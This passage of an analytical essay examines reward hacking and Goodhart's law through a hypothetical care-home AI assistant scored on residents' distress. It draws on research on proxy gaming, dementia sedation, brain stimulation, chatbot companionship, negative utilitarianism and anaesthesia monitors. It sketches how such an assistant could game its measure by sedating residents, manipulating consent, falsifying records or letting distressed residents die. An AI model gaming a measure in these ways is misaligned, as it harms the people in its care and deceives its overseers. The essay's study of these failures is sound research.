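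A scale from 0 to 10 is bounded, so it can't produce the unlimited rewards in these proofs. But in the camera example, where the error can be at most 10 points, a long enough search still loses the residents' whole gain.

### Can a proxy be safe to optimize?

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) work out when a measure can't be gamed. They call a proxy and a true reward hackable if some change of policy raises the expected proxy reward and lowers the expected true reward. Distress ratings are hackable in this sense, because moving from 25 treated residents to 86 silenced and 14 treated improves the score by 214 points but reduces real relief by 44 points.

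Skalse and colleagues prove that when the available policies include all those that choose randomly among actions, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is the same for every policy. The theorem also covers sets of nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies, so limiting the system to those doesn't help.

Allowing an assistant to choose between plans at random can make a score gameable. Suppose plan A achieves nothing, plan B lowers the score by 2 and suffering by 1, and plan C lowers both by 4. The plans rank in the same order by score as by suffering, so nobody can game the score by switching between them. But if the assistant uses C with probability 0.4 and A otherwise, it lowers both quantities by 1.6 on average. Switching from this mixture to B then increases the reduction in the score from 1.6 to 2, while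 the reduction in suffering falls from 1.6 to 1.

If the system chooses from a finite list of policies, a non-trivial unhackable proxy always exists, but it may not be obvious. Skalse and colleagues imagine a robot that cleans a house with three equally important rooms. It is safe to reward the robot for the attic and bedroom, but not for the attic alone, because cleaning the attic would then score higher than cleaning the other two rooms. In this example, the reward can safely omit rooms as long as together they don't outweigh any single rewarded room. An objective that mentions only pain would probably fail this test, since it leaves out company, waking life and having a say.

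The theorem assumes an environment with finitely many states and actions, and a reward that depends only on the current state and action. Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict, because it counts a proxy as hackable even if the problem arises only with behaviour that training would never reach. They stress that a hackable proxy is "far from a guarantee of hacking", and cite a 2022 experiment in which Alexander Pan, Kush Bhatia and Jacob Steinhardt built flawed proxies by hand. Optimizing those proxies led to reward hacking in five of nine settings.

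*Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a less strict definition. It compares results with a base policy, such as how people already do the job, and applies only to proxies that correlate with the true reward under that policy. Optimizing such a proxy is reward hacking if it yields less true reward than the base policy. Whether an assistant is hacking therefore depends on which base policy is used. An assistant that achieves 56 points of relief is hacking if the home's carers used to spend the budget on treating 25 residents, but not if they used to do nothing, even though the assistant silences 86 people.

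The newer definition makes positive guarantees possible. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that the optimal policy for its repaired reward does at least as well as the reference policy, so the repaired reward isn't hackable under this definition. That guarantee is useful in a home with good carers, but in a bad home it would ensure only that the assistant is no worse than the existing care.

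### Values the objective leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses omission in more detail. In its model, a person cares about L attributes of the world but gives a robot an objective that includes only some of them. More of any attribute is better, but limited resources force trade-offs between them. The robot perfectly measures the attributes in its objective, so the model involves only target failure, not measure failure.

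They first prove that if the robot's optimization settles, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible level. Otherwise the robot could lower that attribute further and use the freed resources to raise an attribute the measure includes. The lowest level might be tolerable, so this need not be a disaster.

Their main theorem gives two conditions under which optimizing any fixed, incomplete objective eventually pushes the person's overall utility below any given level. The first is roughly that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns, together with some technical assumptions, are enough for this. The second is that at least one attribute left out of the objective can fall far enough.

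Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a content recommender whose designers care about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. When the objective includes only the first two, overall utility rises, levels off and then falls, so an early test would have shown an improvement. Utility eventually drops below its starting point whichever two attributes the designers include.

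In the care home, the omitted attributes might be waking hours, company and a say in one's own care. Waking hours can fall to zero, and whether that is far enough depends on how much the operator values waking life. The theorem also assumes that nobody updates the objective or restricts the robot's side effects, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that doing either can help.

The operator could add waking life to the objective by subtracting w points for every resident the assistant sedates. With a perfect gauge, sedation is then worth 5 − w points per unit spent, and treatment is worth 1. The optimizer still sedates everyone unless w exceeds 4, so a penalty of 2 or 3 points would give waking life some weight but leave every resident sedated.

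An added term can itself be gamed if it rewards something that is useful only as a step towards the real goal. In an example from *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), reaching the real goal earns a large reward M, but the agent must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state. If the objective also gives M/20 for being at the intermediate step, an agent that maximizes its average reward stays at that step forever. Suppose the operator gives the assistant a small daily bonus for each resident with a dental appointment pending, because appointments lead to treatment. The assistant could collect the bonus every day by making sure that no appointment ever takes place.

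### Overoptimization curves

Gao and colleagues measured how a true reward changes as a system optimizes a proxy for it. Asking people to judge every answer would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used 90% of these to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized language models from the GPT-3 series against each proxy and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

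They optimized in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n answers and the proxy picks the best one. In reinforcement learning, training changes the model itself. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, they found that these curves fitted the gold score R well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d)\qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

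Here α and β are constants fitted separately for each method. Both curves rise and then fall, while the proxy score keeps rising. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β and falls back to zero gain at twice that distance. Reaching that point takes many samples, because d grows very slowly with n. If the peak came at 1,000 samples, the gain would reach zero at about 50 billion. Reinforcement learning can move much further from the starting model.

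Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxy models had a smaller β, so their gold scores declined less. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning had much the same effect as stopping early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings.

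They interpret the two constants using Manheim and Garrabrant's variants. Regressional noise reduces α, the initial slope, but can't by itself explain the fall, because under the normal-noise formula a higher proxy score always means a higher expected gold score. They attribute the fall mainly to the extremal variant, as optimized answers become unlike anything the proxy learned from. Kwa and colleagues later suggested that errors in these proxies depend on real quality, which would explain why the fall occurs despite the light tails they found in open reward models.

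These curves have two limits when applied to suffering. The gold model stands for the judgements people give, and Gao and colleagues leave out any mismatch between those judgements and what people actually want. In the care home, that would leave out the gap between a carer's rating and what the resident feels. They also considered their models too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and warned that the curves might not hold for more capable systems. The gaming that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found in frontier models suggests that this warning now applies.

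### Finding the peak in advance

If the operator knew where the curve peaked, he could stop there. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that nobody can know this beforehand for general-purpose AI. Training data are finite and every written objective is incomplete, so a trained system always differs somewhat from what its developers intended. They argue that unless developers can describe this difference mathematically, they can't tell whether it is harmless or would become disastrous under strong optimization. They conclude that developers need a principled limit on optimization.

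Gao and colleagues could predict the peak for different proxy sizes because they had the gold score. A care home has only the proxy, which keeps improving after the peak, so their result doesn't contradict Maier and colleagues' argument, which is convincing on this point. Maier and colleagues' further claim, that the harmful form of Goodhart's law is plausibly the default, is a judgement about real systems and doesn't follow from the mathematics alone. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) removes the independence assumption from the formal treatment and also allows for a benign case.

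Prediction is harder still when a system changes its surroundings. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suspect that the strong law applies to almost any algorithm deployed in a complex environment that it changes, and they consider tests that miss such effects very insufficient. Maier and colleagues mention the same feedback but leave it out of their argument because research on it is too preliminary. A care assistant affects how residents behave every day. Residents who learn that complaints lead nowhere may complain less next month, and a test on last month's ratings wouldn't detect that change.

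Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, suggests that developers train a system only to report accurate probabilities and that the user apply preferences afterwards. If missing a resident's pain is nine times as bad as giving an unnecessary painkiller, the home should offer the painkiller whenever the probability of pain is above 10%. Gans proves that, under certain conditions on how training works, this approach is at least as good as building the preferences into training, though it can be worse if people find probabilities hard to use. Training of this kind doesn't reward the estimator for underestimating pain. But if the home then tells the assistant to minimize the estimated probability of pain, silencing is rewarded again wherever it fools the estimator.

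## Sedation, pleasant stimulation and the ending of experience

An assistant scored on a perfect measure of suffering could still lower its score by changing how a resident feels without addressing the cause. It could sedate her, stimulate her brain or keep her company with a pleasant voice. People have tried all three on other people, so there is evidence about how far each one relieves suffering and what other effects it has.

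### Antipsychotics in dementia care

The care-home calculation assumed that a sedative ends suffering. The antipsychotics that doctors give to agitated people with dementia do much less. The Cochrane review *Antipsychotics for agitation and psychosis in people with Alzheimer's disease* (2021) covered 24 placebo-controlled trials with 6,090 participants. The newer atypical drugs, such as risperidone, probably reduced agitation by 0.21 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 58% of treated patients would be calmer than the average patient on placebo, compared with 50% if the drug did nothing. The same drugs nearly doubled the risk of sleepiness. Agitation scales rate behaviour, so sleepiness could account for part of this small benefit.

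The review also suggests why the drugs seem to work better on the ward than in trials. Symptoms often improve by themselves, as they did in the placebo groups, and a carer who sees a resident settle after a tablet will naturally credit the tablet. An AI assistant that learned from the home's log would make the same mistake unless it could compare treated residents with similar untreated ones.

Mok, Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Multiple adverse outcomes associated with antipsychotic use in people with dementia*, followed 35,339 people in England who started an antipsychotic after a dementia diagnosis, and matched each with up to 15 who had not. Within 90 days, 4.48% of the users had pneumonia, compared with 1.49% of the others, or about one extra case for every 33 people treated. Strokes, fractures and kidney injuries were also more common. The study is observational, and an early, unnoticed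 pneumonia may sometimes have caused the agitation that led to the prescription. But the users had no higher risk of appendicitis or gallbladder inflammation, which the researchers included as a check because neither has a known link to the drugs. This makes it less likely that the users were simply in worse health from the start. A distress rating on the evening after a dose would show none of these harms.

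Some American nursing homes have used the drugs mainly to make residents easier to manage. Human Rights Watch's *Why Are Nursing Homes Drugging Dementia Patients Without Their Consent* (2018) reports that staff said they gave them for their own convenience, and that some did not know of any policy on informed consent. In *US Nursing Homes Misuse Drugs to Control Residents* (2018), Hannah Flamm, a Human Rights Watch fellow, says that staff often interpret "urgent expressions of pain or distress as disruptive behavior". Interviews like these can't show how common this use of the drugs is, but staff at Orchard Care Homes also used to misread agitation in much the same way.

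### What happened when regulators counted one class of drug

In 2012 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the US agency that runs public health insurance for older people, started a partnership to improve dementia care in nursing homes. It measured quality by the rate of antipsychotic prescribing, and later included antipsychotic use in the homes' star ratings. The policy succeeded by that measure. *Impact of national partnership to improve dementia care on antipsychotic use duration* cites CMS figures showing that the share of residents given antipsychotics fell from 23.9% in 2011 to 14.5% in 2021.

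Counting only antipsychotics leaves out other sedating drugs. Maust, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Association of the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services' National Partnership*, examined prescriptions for 637,426 people in long-term care between 2009 and 2014. Antipsychotic use was already falling by 0.53% a quarter before the partnership, and afterwards it fell more slowly, by 0.29% a quarter. The use of mood stabilizers such as valproic acid, an epilepsy drug that can also sedate, was already growing and then grew faster. By the end of 2014, 20.1% of residents were taking one. Maust and colleagues conclude that antipsychotic use alone "may be an inadequate proxy for quality of care", and that measuring it may have encouraged doctors to switch to drugs with a worse balance of risk and benefit. The study compares trends before and after the partnership began, with no group of homes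 outside it, so it can't prove that the measure caused the switch.

Later figures fit the same explanation. The inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) found that about 80% of long-stay residents received some psychotropic drug from 2011 through 2019. According to the inspector general's report, as quoted by the residents' advocacy group Consumer Voice, antipsychotic use fell from 31% to 22% over those years while anticonvulsant use rose from 28% to 40%. Even the fall in antipsychotics is uncertain, because some homes recorded false diagnoses of schizophrenia to keep residents out of the count. The pattern was similar in nursing homes for veterans, which had incentives to cut both antipsychotics and benzodiazepines. According to the University of Michigan's *Good news, bad news on risky medication use in nursing homes*, the share of veterans with dementia on either drug fell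 by about 6 percentage points between 2009 and 2018, while the use of antiepileptics and mood stabilizers rose.

*Off‐Label Initiation of Gabapentin and Valproic Acid Among Long‐Stay Nursing Home Residents* (Gerlach, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined who received the substitutes in 2021. Of 29,585 residents who started valproic acid, about 65% had no diagnosis for which US regulators had approved it. Among those with dementia in this group, fewer than a third had any recorded behavioural symptoms. An earlier Cochrane review, cited in the paper, found that valproic acid did not help with agitation in dementia and caused sedation. Records of diagnoses don't show what a doctor intended, and the study counted only symptoms that carers noted in a seven-day window. Gerlach and colleagues consider several possible explanations, including avoiding scrutiny and a shortage of other ways to manage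 pain and distress.

The operator who bans sedation to get residents treated therefore has to decide what the ban covers. If it lists drugs, an optimizer will look for a sedating drug that isn't on the list, as doctors may have done without being told to. A ban based on an effect, such as hours spent awake and alert, is harder to evade, but someone then has to measure alertness too, and residents with epilepsy will still need drugs that make them drowsy.

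### When sedation is acceptable

Palliative medicine sometimes accepts sedation as treatment. *A Review on the Management of Symptoms in Patients with Incurable Cancer* gives the European Association for Palliative Care's definition, in which doctors lower a patient's consciousness, under monitoring, to relieve suffering that nothing else relieves. It is a last resort for "refractory" symptoms, which persist after doctors have tried every tolerable treatment that leaves consciousness intact. *Family members' experiences of palliative sedation* uses a similar definition, which requires sedation to be ethically acceptable to the patient, the family and the staff. It distinguishes sedation from euthanasia by intent, since the aim is not to end life.

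Poor pain control alone does not justify sedation. According to *Beyond the Ladder*, a guide to bedside pain care, doctors should first clarify what the patient wants, address any reversible cause, and improve the treatment of each symptom. They may sedate the patient only after these steps, and only as deeply as relief requires.

These rules set three conditions for sedation: the patient consents, the sedation is no deeper than the suffering requires, and no other treatment would work. Sedating the woman with the abscess fails all three, since nobody asked her, deep sleep is far more than a toothache requires, and a dentist could have treated her. A developer could write the conditions into the assistant's instructions, but the assistant can game each of them too.

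| Condition | What it requires | How an assistant could appear to meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | The patient, or someone entitled to speak for her, understands and agrees | Ask when she is exhausted, or describe the alternatives to her daughter as hopeless |
| Proportion | The lightest sedation that relieves the suffering | Log the suffering as worse than it is |
| Exhausted alternatives | Every tolerable treatment has failed | Try treatments at doses too low to work, or never find a date for the dentist |

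Even experts disagree about how to apply the conditions. Juth, Lindblad and colleagues (2010), in *European Association for Palliative Care (EAPC) framework for palliative sedation*, criticized an earlier version of the European guidance for leaving unclear what makes a symptom refractory and how this relates to suffering being intolerable. Doctors can handle some vagueness by arguing about each case. The vagueness is more dangerous when the assistant gets a better score from sedation and also reports whether the alternatives have failed. The operator would do better to give that judgement to a person whose own results don't depend on the distress score.

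### Pain that no longer bothers the patient

In the 1940s, surgeons cut connections in the frontal lobes of patients with severe chronic pain. Many of the patients said afterwards that the pain was still there but no longer bothered them. Surgeons later got similar results from small lesions in the cingulate cortex, a region on the inner surface of each hemisphere. The title of Eldon Foltz and Lowell White's 1962 paper on such operations has the word "relief" in quotation marks. Some patients on morphine also say that they still feel pain but don't mind it.

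Whether this counts as relief depends partly on what the scale measures. A patient might rate the strength of her pain at 7 and its unpleasantness at 1. An assistant scored on strength would see no benefit in the treatment, while one scored on unpleasantness would see almost complete success. Unpleasantness is closer to what most people mean by suffering. The International Association for the Study of Pain also includes unpleasantness in its definition of pain, so a sensation that a person doesn't mind at all may not strictly be pain.

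Indifference to pain may bring two losses that count against calling it relief. The first is the loss of pain as a warning. A woman who no longer minds her toothache has less reason to complain about it, and the abscess can spread. This matters little to someone dying of cancer whose doctors already know the cause and can't remove it. The second is that the indifference may extend beyond pain. Patients often became apathetic and lost initiative after frontal surgery, so some of them may have minded the pain less because they cared less about everything. The later cingulate operations seem to have done less damage of this kind, but they sometimes still did some.

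A carer could check for the second loss by watching whether the patient still cares about other things. If she is still annoyed by a cold supper and upset when her daughter cancels a visit, the treatment has removed something specific, and it is fair to call that relief. If neither bothers her, the lower distress score partly reflects the loss of her attachments.

### Brain stimulation

In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner reported that rats would press a lever to send electric current into their own brains. They implanted electrodes in several regions, and each press switched on the current briefly. Rats with electrodes in some areas, particularly the septal area near the front of the brain, pressed hundreds of times an hour and nearly stopped when the experimenters turned off the current. Pressing the lever shows that an animal wants the current but not that it enjoys it, although newspapers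 and later researchers wrote of "pleasure centres".

In 1991, Kent Berridge and Elliot Valenstein stimulated the hypothalamus of rats in a way that made them eat more, and watched the rats' faces while sweet and bitter tastes reached their tongues. Rats lick their lips at tastes they like and gape at those they dislike. The stimulation did not increase the rats' signs of liking. Berridge and others have since argued that the brain produces "wanting" and "liking" by partly separate mechanisms.

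Human patients have given mixed accounts of how brain stimulation feels. *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man* (1963), by the psychiatrist Robert Heath, describes two patients who were given a device for stimulating their own brains. One often pressed the septal button and said it felt good, as if he were approaching orgasm, but he could never reach it, and his sometimes frantic pressing frustrated him. The other pressed one button most often even though it irritated him, because it seemed to bring back a memory he couldn't quite grasp. Heath concluded that patients will stimulate some regions at a high rate for reasons other than pleasure.

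Other patients clearly reported pleasure. In *Toward a Psychocivilized Society*, the physiologist José Delgado describes three people with epilepsy who had pleasant sensations when he stimulated their brains. One, a 36-year-old woman, felt a pleasant tingling down the left side of her body and started giggling and joking. In a notorious 1972 experiment that aimed to change a gay man's sexual orientation, Heath and a colleague reported that the man became euphoric and protested when they disconnected him. Berridge has questioned whether such accounts show intense pleasure or only intense desire.

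*Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy, Jarden and colleagues, 1986) describes the most detailed case, a 48-year-old woman with an electrode in her right thalamus, a relay for sensation deep in the brain. Her surgeons had implanted it to help her cope with chronic pain, and she controlled the current with a dial. According to a passage from the case report quoted in Boing Boing's *Brain implant results in non-stop self-stimulation* (2008), the current also gave her pleasurable erotic sensations, stronger at high settings, that did not lead to orgasm. She used the device compulsively, although it sometimes set off a racing heartbeat.

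Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008) reproduces an account of a woman who used a dial to stimulate her own brain through an implant. She developed a chronic ulcer on the finger she used on the dial, and she tampered with the device to get more current. She sometimes begged for someone to limit her access to it, then demanded it back soon afterwards. Over two years she also had frequent attacks of anxiety and became almost completely inactive.

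This patient felt pleasure, but her desire for stimulation was out of proportion to any benefit she saw in it, since she asked for help to stop. A system that inferred enjoyment from how often people choose something would have rated her treatment a great success, although a perfect measure of suffering would have registered her anxiety. None of these reports describes a person whom stimulation left lastingly content. But they cover only a few seriously ill patients, and better-placed electrodes might produce lasting contentment.

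### Chatbots as company

Pleasant conversation is a much milder intervention, and an AI assistant can provide it without surgery. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), participants who talked to a chatbot over seven days became less lonely. Loneliness fell slightly more among those who sent more messages (a coefficient of 0.08, barely statistically significant by the usual threshold), but the length of their messages made no clear difference.

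*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, describes a larger and longer trial. The trial randomly assigned 981 people to nine versions of a daily task with ChatGPT, which combined text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice with personal, non-personal or open-ended conversation. Participants were asked to chat for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Loneliness fell slightly, by 0.02 in the regression model, on a scale from 1 to 4 where starting scores had a standard deviation of 0.77. Participants also spent slightly less time with other people. Every group used a chatbot, so holidays or the season could explain both changes.

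Participants who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended up lonelier, saw less of other people and depended on the chatbot more. But in the earlier seven-day study, people who wrote more benefited more. Neither result shows the effect of chatting more, because in both studies people chose how much to chat. People may use a chatbot more because they find it comforting or because they are getting lonelier.

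The random assignment gives better evidence about the chatbot's design. For a given amount of use, the voice versions left people slightly less lonely than text did, by 0.03 to 0.04 in the model, though the advantage disappeared with heavy use. But people used the engaging voice for 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 minutes for text, and adjusting for use when the treatment itself changes it can distort a randomized result.

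*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared chatbot use with another activity, which Fang and colleagues did not do. For three weeks, one group talked to a companion chatbot for at least ten minutes on most days while another group played word games. The trial found no significant difference in loneliness, social health or relationships, but chatbot users reported a stronger desire to connect socially after one week (1.95 against 1.46) and after two. The conversations may have made them want company more, or may have left a need unmet.

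These studies suggest that, over a few weeks, a chatbot's company neither greatly reduces loneliness nor obviously causes it. None of them ran longer than four weeks, whereas care home residents might talk to the assistant for years. The outcome to watch is contact with other people. Suppose a resident's loneliness rating falls from 6 to 4 because she chats with the assistant every evening, and her daughter, reassured by the lower score, visits once a month instead of twice. The resident may feel better, but she has lost half of her daughter's visits, and a score based only on how lonely she feels gives the assistant no reason to mention the loss.

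### The experience machine

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick imagined a perfect version of such comforts, a machine that could give you any experience you wanted. You would float in a tank with electrodes in your brain, thinking that you were writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick expected most readers to refuse to plug in for life, and suggested three reasons. People want to do certain things, not just have the experience of doing them. They want to be a certain kind of person, which someone floating in a tank is not. They also want contact with a reality that people did not make. If those reasons are good, a life can go worse even though nothing in it feels worse.

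Hedonists, who hold that only pleasure and pain make a life go well or badly, reply that people may refuse because they distrust the machine, or because they prefer the life they already have to an unfamiliar one. Felipe De Brigard tested the second possibility in a 2010 study by asking students to imagine that they had been living in such a machine all along and could now leave it. When he told them nothing about the life outside, nearly half chose to stay. The answers suggest that attachment to the status quo explains part of the original reaction. They don't show that reality has no value, since about half of the students wanted to leave a pleasant life for an unknown one.

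Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) imagines an AI choosing such outcomes for everyone. He calls it "perverse instantiation" when an AI satisfies a final goal in a way that violates the intentions of the programmers who defined it. An AI told to make people smile might paralyse their facial muscles into permanent grins. One told to make people happy might implant electrodes in the pleasure centres of their brains. It might even copy their minds into computers, record one minute of ecstasy and play it on a loop. Bostrom adds that the AI might understand that the programmers didn't mean this, but its goal would still be to make people happy, not to do what the programmers meant.

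The paralysed smile is a measure failure, since it leaves people as miserable as before. The electrodes are at most a target failure, and a consistent hedonist can deny that they are a failure at all. If they produced real and lasting pleasure, without the craving seen in the patients of Heath and of Portenoy and colleagues, people with the electrodes would be better off by the hedonist's standard than almost anyone alive. The argument is strongest for someone whose other prospects are bad. If the woman in the care home had an untreatable disease and a year of pain ahead, it would be hard to call a year of convincing happiness a harm.

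Yet Nozick leaves the choice to the person who will enter the machine, whereas Bostrom's AI makes it for her. A hedonist has practical reasons to prefer Nozick's arrangement, because hedonism could be false and the pleasure could turn out to be craving. Asking first does little harm if the machine really is good, since people who want it can still say yes. But these reasons give consent only instrumental value, so an AI confident enough that hedonism is true and that its electrodes produce pleasure would have no reason to ask.

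An assistant told only to reduce suffering would have less reason to induce ecstasy than Bostrom's machine has. Its scale stops at 0, so once a resident feels no distress, further pleasure doesn't improve the score. It would choose stimulation only if that were an easier way to reach 0 than putting the resident to sleep, which is unlikely when sleep takes only a tablet.

### No experience, no suffering

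Death keeps suffering at 0 permanently, while sleep does so only temporarily, so a goal of minimizing suffering seems to favor death. Karl Popper had proposed that ethics should aim at "the least amount of avoidable suffering for all" instead of the greatest happiness, a position now known as negative utilitarianism. The philosopher R. N. Smart replied in *Negative Utilitarianism* (1958) with the case of a ruler who has a weapon that can kill all of humanity instantly and painlessly. Using it would prevent the suffering that some people would certainly experience before dying naturally, so on Popper's principle the ruler has a duty to use it, though almost anyone would call that wicked.

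Smart acknowledges that Popper had two further principles, against tyranny and in favour of tolerating the tolerant, and that the "benevolent world-exploder" may violate both. He thinks someone who takes minimizing suffering seriously ought to override them in such a case. He also grants that a negative principle has a political advantage, because people agree more readily about evils than about goods. Developers who want an objective everyone can accept may find reducing suffering attractive for the same reason.

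The problem also appears across a whole care home. Suppose 90 residents have a distress rating of 2 and ten have a rating of 8, for an average of 2.6. If those ten die, the average falls to 2.0 although nobody feels any better. An assistant told to lower the average would score better whenever one of the most distressed residents died, and would have no reason to call a doctor when one of them fell ill.

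Subtracting a fixed penalty for each death doesn't reliably solve this. Suppose the objective adds up distress over the rest of each person's life, and everyone's daily rating is 2. A resident with three years to live has 2,190 points of future distress (3 × 365 × 2), while a young carer with 60 years to live has 43,800. A penalty of 10,000 points would outweigh the distress prevented by the resident's death, but not by the carer's. The more life someone has ahead of her, the more suffering her death prevents and the larger the penalty has to be. Smart alludes to this implication of negative utilitarianism when he cites the saying that those whom the gods love die young.

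The philosopher Simon Knutsson (2019) does not deny that negative utilitarianism has this implication, but he argues that its rivals have similar ones. Traditional utilitarianism aims at the greatest sum of well-being, with suffering counted as negative, so it would approve of killing everyone if their replacements were even slightly happier in total. In one of Knutsson's examples, the world is a paradise without suffering, and traditional utilitarianism still endorses killing its inhabitants to make room for slightly happier beings. Negative utilitarianism would not require this, because there is no suffering to prevent. Knutsson finds killing for the sake of additional happiness more objectionable than killing to prevent something terrible.

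He also considers the usual utilitarian defences. One is that such killing would hardly ever be the best act in practice. For example, sentient life could evolve again after an extinction, people who survive might reduce the suffering of wild animals, and there are strong tactical reasons to cooperate with people who hold other values. Another defence is that utilitarians do better by adopting firm rules and a decent character than by calculating each act. Knutsson replies that the killing would still count as right if it had the best results, because this defence doesn't change the standard of rightness. He finds none of the defences more convincing for one theory than for the other.

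His argument works as a comparison. Someone who rejects negative utilitarianism for endorsing world destruction, and then adopts traditional utilitarianism, needs to explain why endorsing replacement is better. The argument should not reassure a developer, because changing the objective from least suffering to most happiness would only change the circumstances in which killing raises the score. In the care home, an assistant scored on the residents' total happiness could raise its score by moving out the ten most miserable residents and giving their beds to cheerful newcomers. The practical defences are also weaker for a machine than for a philosopher, because they rest on forecasts that the machine would make itself.

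In *Exit Duty Generator*, Häyry (2023) tries to repair negative utilitarianism by replacing its hedonistic theory of value with one based on needs, to avoid the duty to end all sentient life. A developer could take a similar approach, but would then have to measure whether an assistant is frustrating a person's needs, which is harder than rating pain and can also be gamed.

A simpler protection is to exclude death and permanent unconsciousness from the assistant's options, whatever their effect on the score, and to leave decisions about deep sedation to people applying the palliative conditions. The exclusion has to cover omissions as well as acts, because an assistant that never harmed anyone directly could still let a resident die by failing to report her pneumonia.

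## Hiding distress and falsifying the record

Sedatives and electrodes change what a person feels. An assistant can also lower the suffering score without changing what she feels, by altering her facial expression, the log or the software that averages the ratings. Anaesthetists have some of the clearest evidence of how badly a measure can fail in this way, because they routinely give patients drugs that stop all movement but do not relieve pain.

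### Awake volunteers with an anaesthetic reading

Surgeons often need a patient's muscles slack, so the anaesthetist adds a neuromuscular blocking drug, which stops nerves from working the muscles. If the anaesthetic is too weak, the patient can wake up unable to move or call out. Many hospitals therefore use a monitor that computes the bispectral index (BIS), a number from 0 to 100 based on electrical signals from the forehead. Wide-awake people score in the high nineties, and anaesthetists aim for below 60 during surgery.

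In 2015 the anaesthetist Peter Schuller and his colleagues gave blocking drugs to ten volunteers who worked in anaesthesia and had received no anaesthetic. They gave suxamethonium (also called succinylcholine) first and rocuronium later. A blood pressure cuff kept the drugs out of one forearm, so the volunteers could show they were awake by answering questions with hand signals.

The index still fell to about 80 at once, and several minutes later it dropped sharply again. *Paralyzed while awake. Part 2* gives the median reading as 66 after suxamethonium and 73 after rocuronium, which suggests sedation more than surgical anaesthesia. But the lowest readings on the two versions of the monitor were 44 and 47, and some volunteers stayed below 60 for several minutes. The readings returned to normal only after the volunteers could move again. In a smaller experiment in 2003, three researchers had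 themselves paralysed, and their readings fell from 96 or 97 to lows between 9 and 64.

The 2015 volunteers' own accounts appeared in *Awake Total Neuromuscular Blockade as Experienced by Anesthesiologist Volunteers* (Schuller, Voss and Barry, 2024). According to *Paralyzed while awake. Part 1*, suxamethonium made the whole body feel profoundly heavy, whereas paralysis with rocuronium felt no different from lying comfortably at rest. Anxiety was common, and one volunteer said, "I honestly felt that I was going to die". The index fell with both drugs, so no one could tell from a low reading whether the person was comfortable or terrified.

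### How muscle activity misleads the monitor

Electrodes on the forehead pick up signals from the muscles of the face and scalp as well as from the brain. The two signals overlap in frequency, especially at high frequencies, where activity tends to raise the index. A blocking drug removes the muscle signal, so the index falls even though the brain is as active as before. Schuller's team also recorded the volunteers' brain activity with a conventional 22-channel machine and saw no change except the loss of muscle and eye-movement traces.

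It is less clear whether the index depends on muscle by design. The manufacturer has never fully disclosed the algorithm, and Connor (2022), in *Open Reimplementation of the BIS Algorithms for Depth of Anesthesia*, gave this as a reason to reconstruct it: "We do not actually know what we are measuring". His later reconstruction doesn't appear to use muscle activity by design, though he accepts that paralysis may lower the number. But *data driven investigation of bispectral index algorithm* used records from 5,427 patients to identify which signals reproduce the index, and muscle power was one of the four inputs in its decision tree. Both findings can be true, because waking patients usually tense their faces and an algorithm could therefore come to depend on muscle without anyone intending it.

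Other monitors have the same weakness. Schuller, Pretorius and Newbery (2023), in *Response of the GE Entropy™ monitor to neuromuscular block in awake volunteers*, played the 2015 recordings into a device that analyses brain signals differently. Its main index fell below 60 in 17 of 19 trials. The same group then tried a third device, the Conox, which has one index for consciousness and another for how strongly a patient would respond to a painful stimulus. *Response of the Conox quantitative electroencephalographic monitor to neuromuscular block* (Schuller, Pretorius and Newbery, 2025) reports that the consciousness index fell below 60 in 15 of 19 trials and the other index in 11. All these results come from the same ten people, so they add little evidence about how common the problem is among patients.

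The index is still useful. *Paralyzed while awake. Part 2* cites at least six clinical trials in which BIS monitoring reduced the number of patients who woke during surgery, although two of them compared it with another alarm rather than ordinary practice. In other studies, researchers gave a blocking drug to people who were already anaesthetised, with readings between 40 and 50, and the readings changed little or not at all. This fits the muscle explanation, since a deeply anaesthetised person's face has little muscle activity for the drug to remove. The monitor can therefore pass a test on anaesthetised patients but fail to detect that a paralysed patient is awake, which is when it is most needed.

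Patients sometimes wake while paralysed. Of 886 patients who had a breathing tube inserted at an American emergency department, 66 (7.4%) had possibly or definitely been aware while paralysed, according to JournalFeed's *Mounting Evidence that Paralysis Awareness is a Big Problem*. Only five of these cases were definite. An earlier study of 388 patients, summarised by Tran (2022), found awareness more often after rocuronium, but the larger study found no such link.

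Patients seem to respond during surgery more often than they remember it afterwards. *Are we really unconscious in “unconscious” states?* reviews studies that used a cuff like Schuller's on patients under general anaesthesia. By some estimates, as many as 44% squeezed a hand when asked. Without the cuff they could not have responded, though a squeeze doesn't prove that a patient was in pain.

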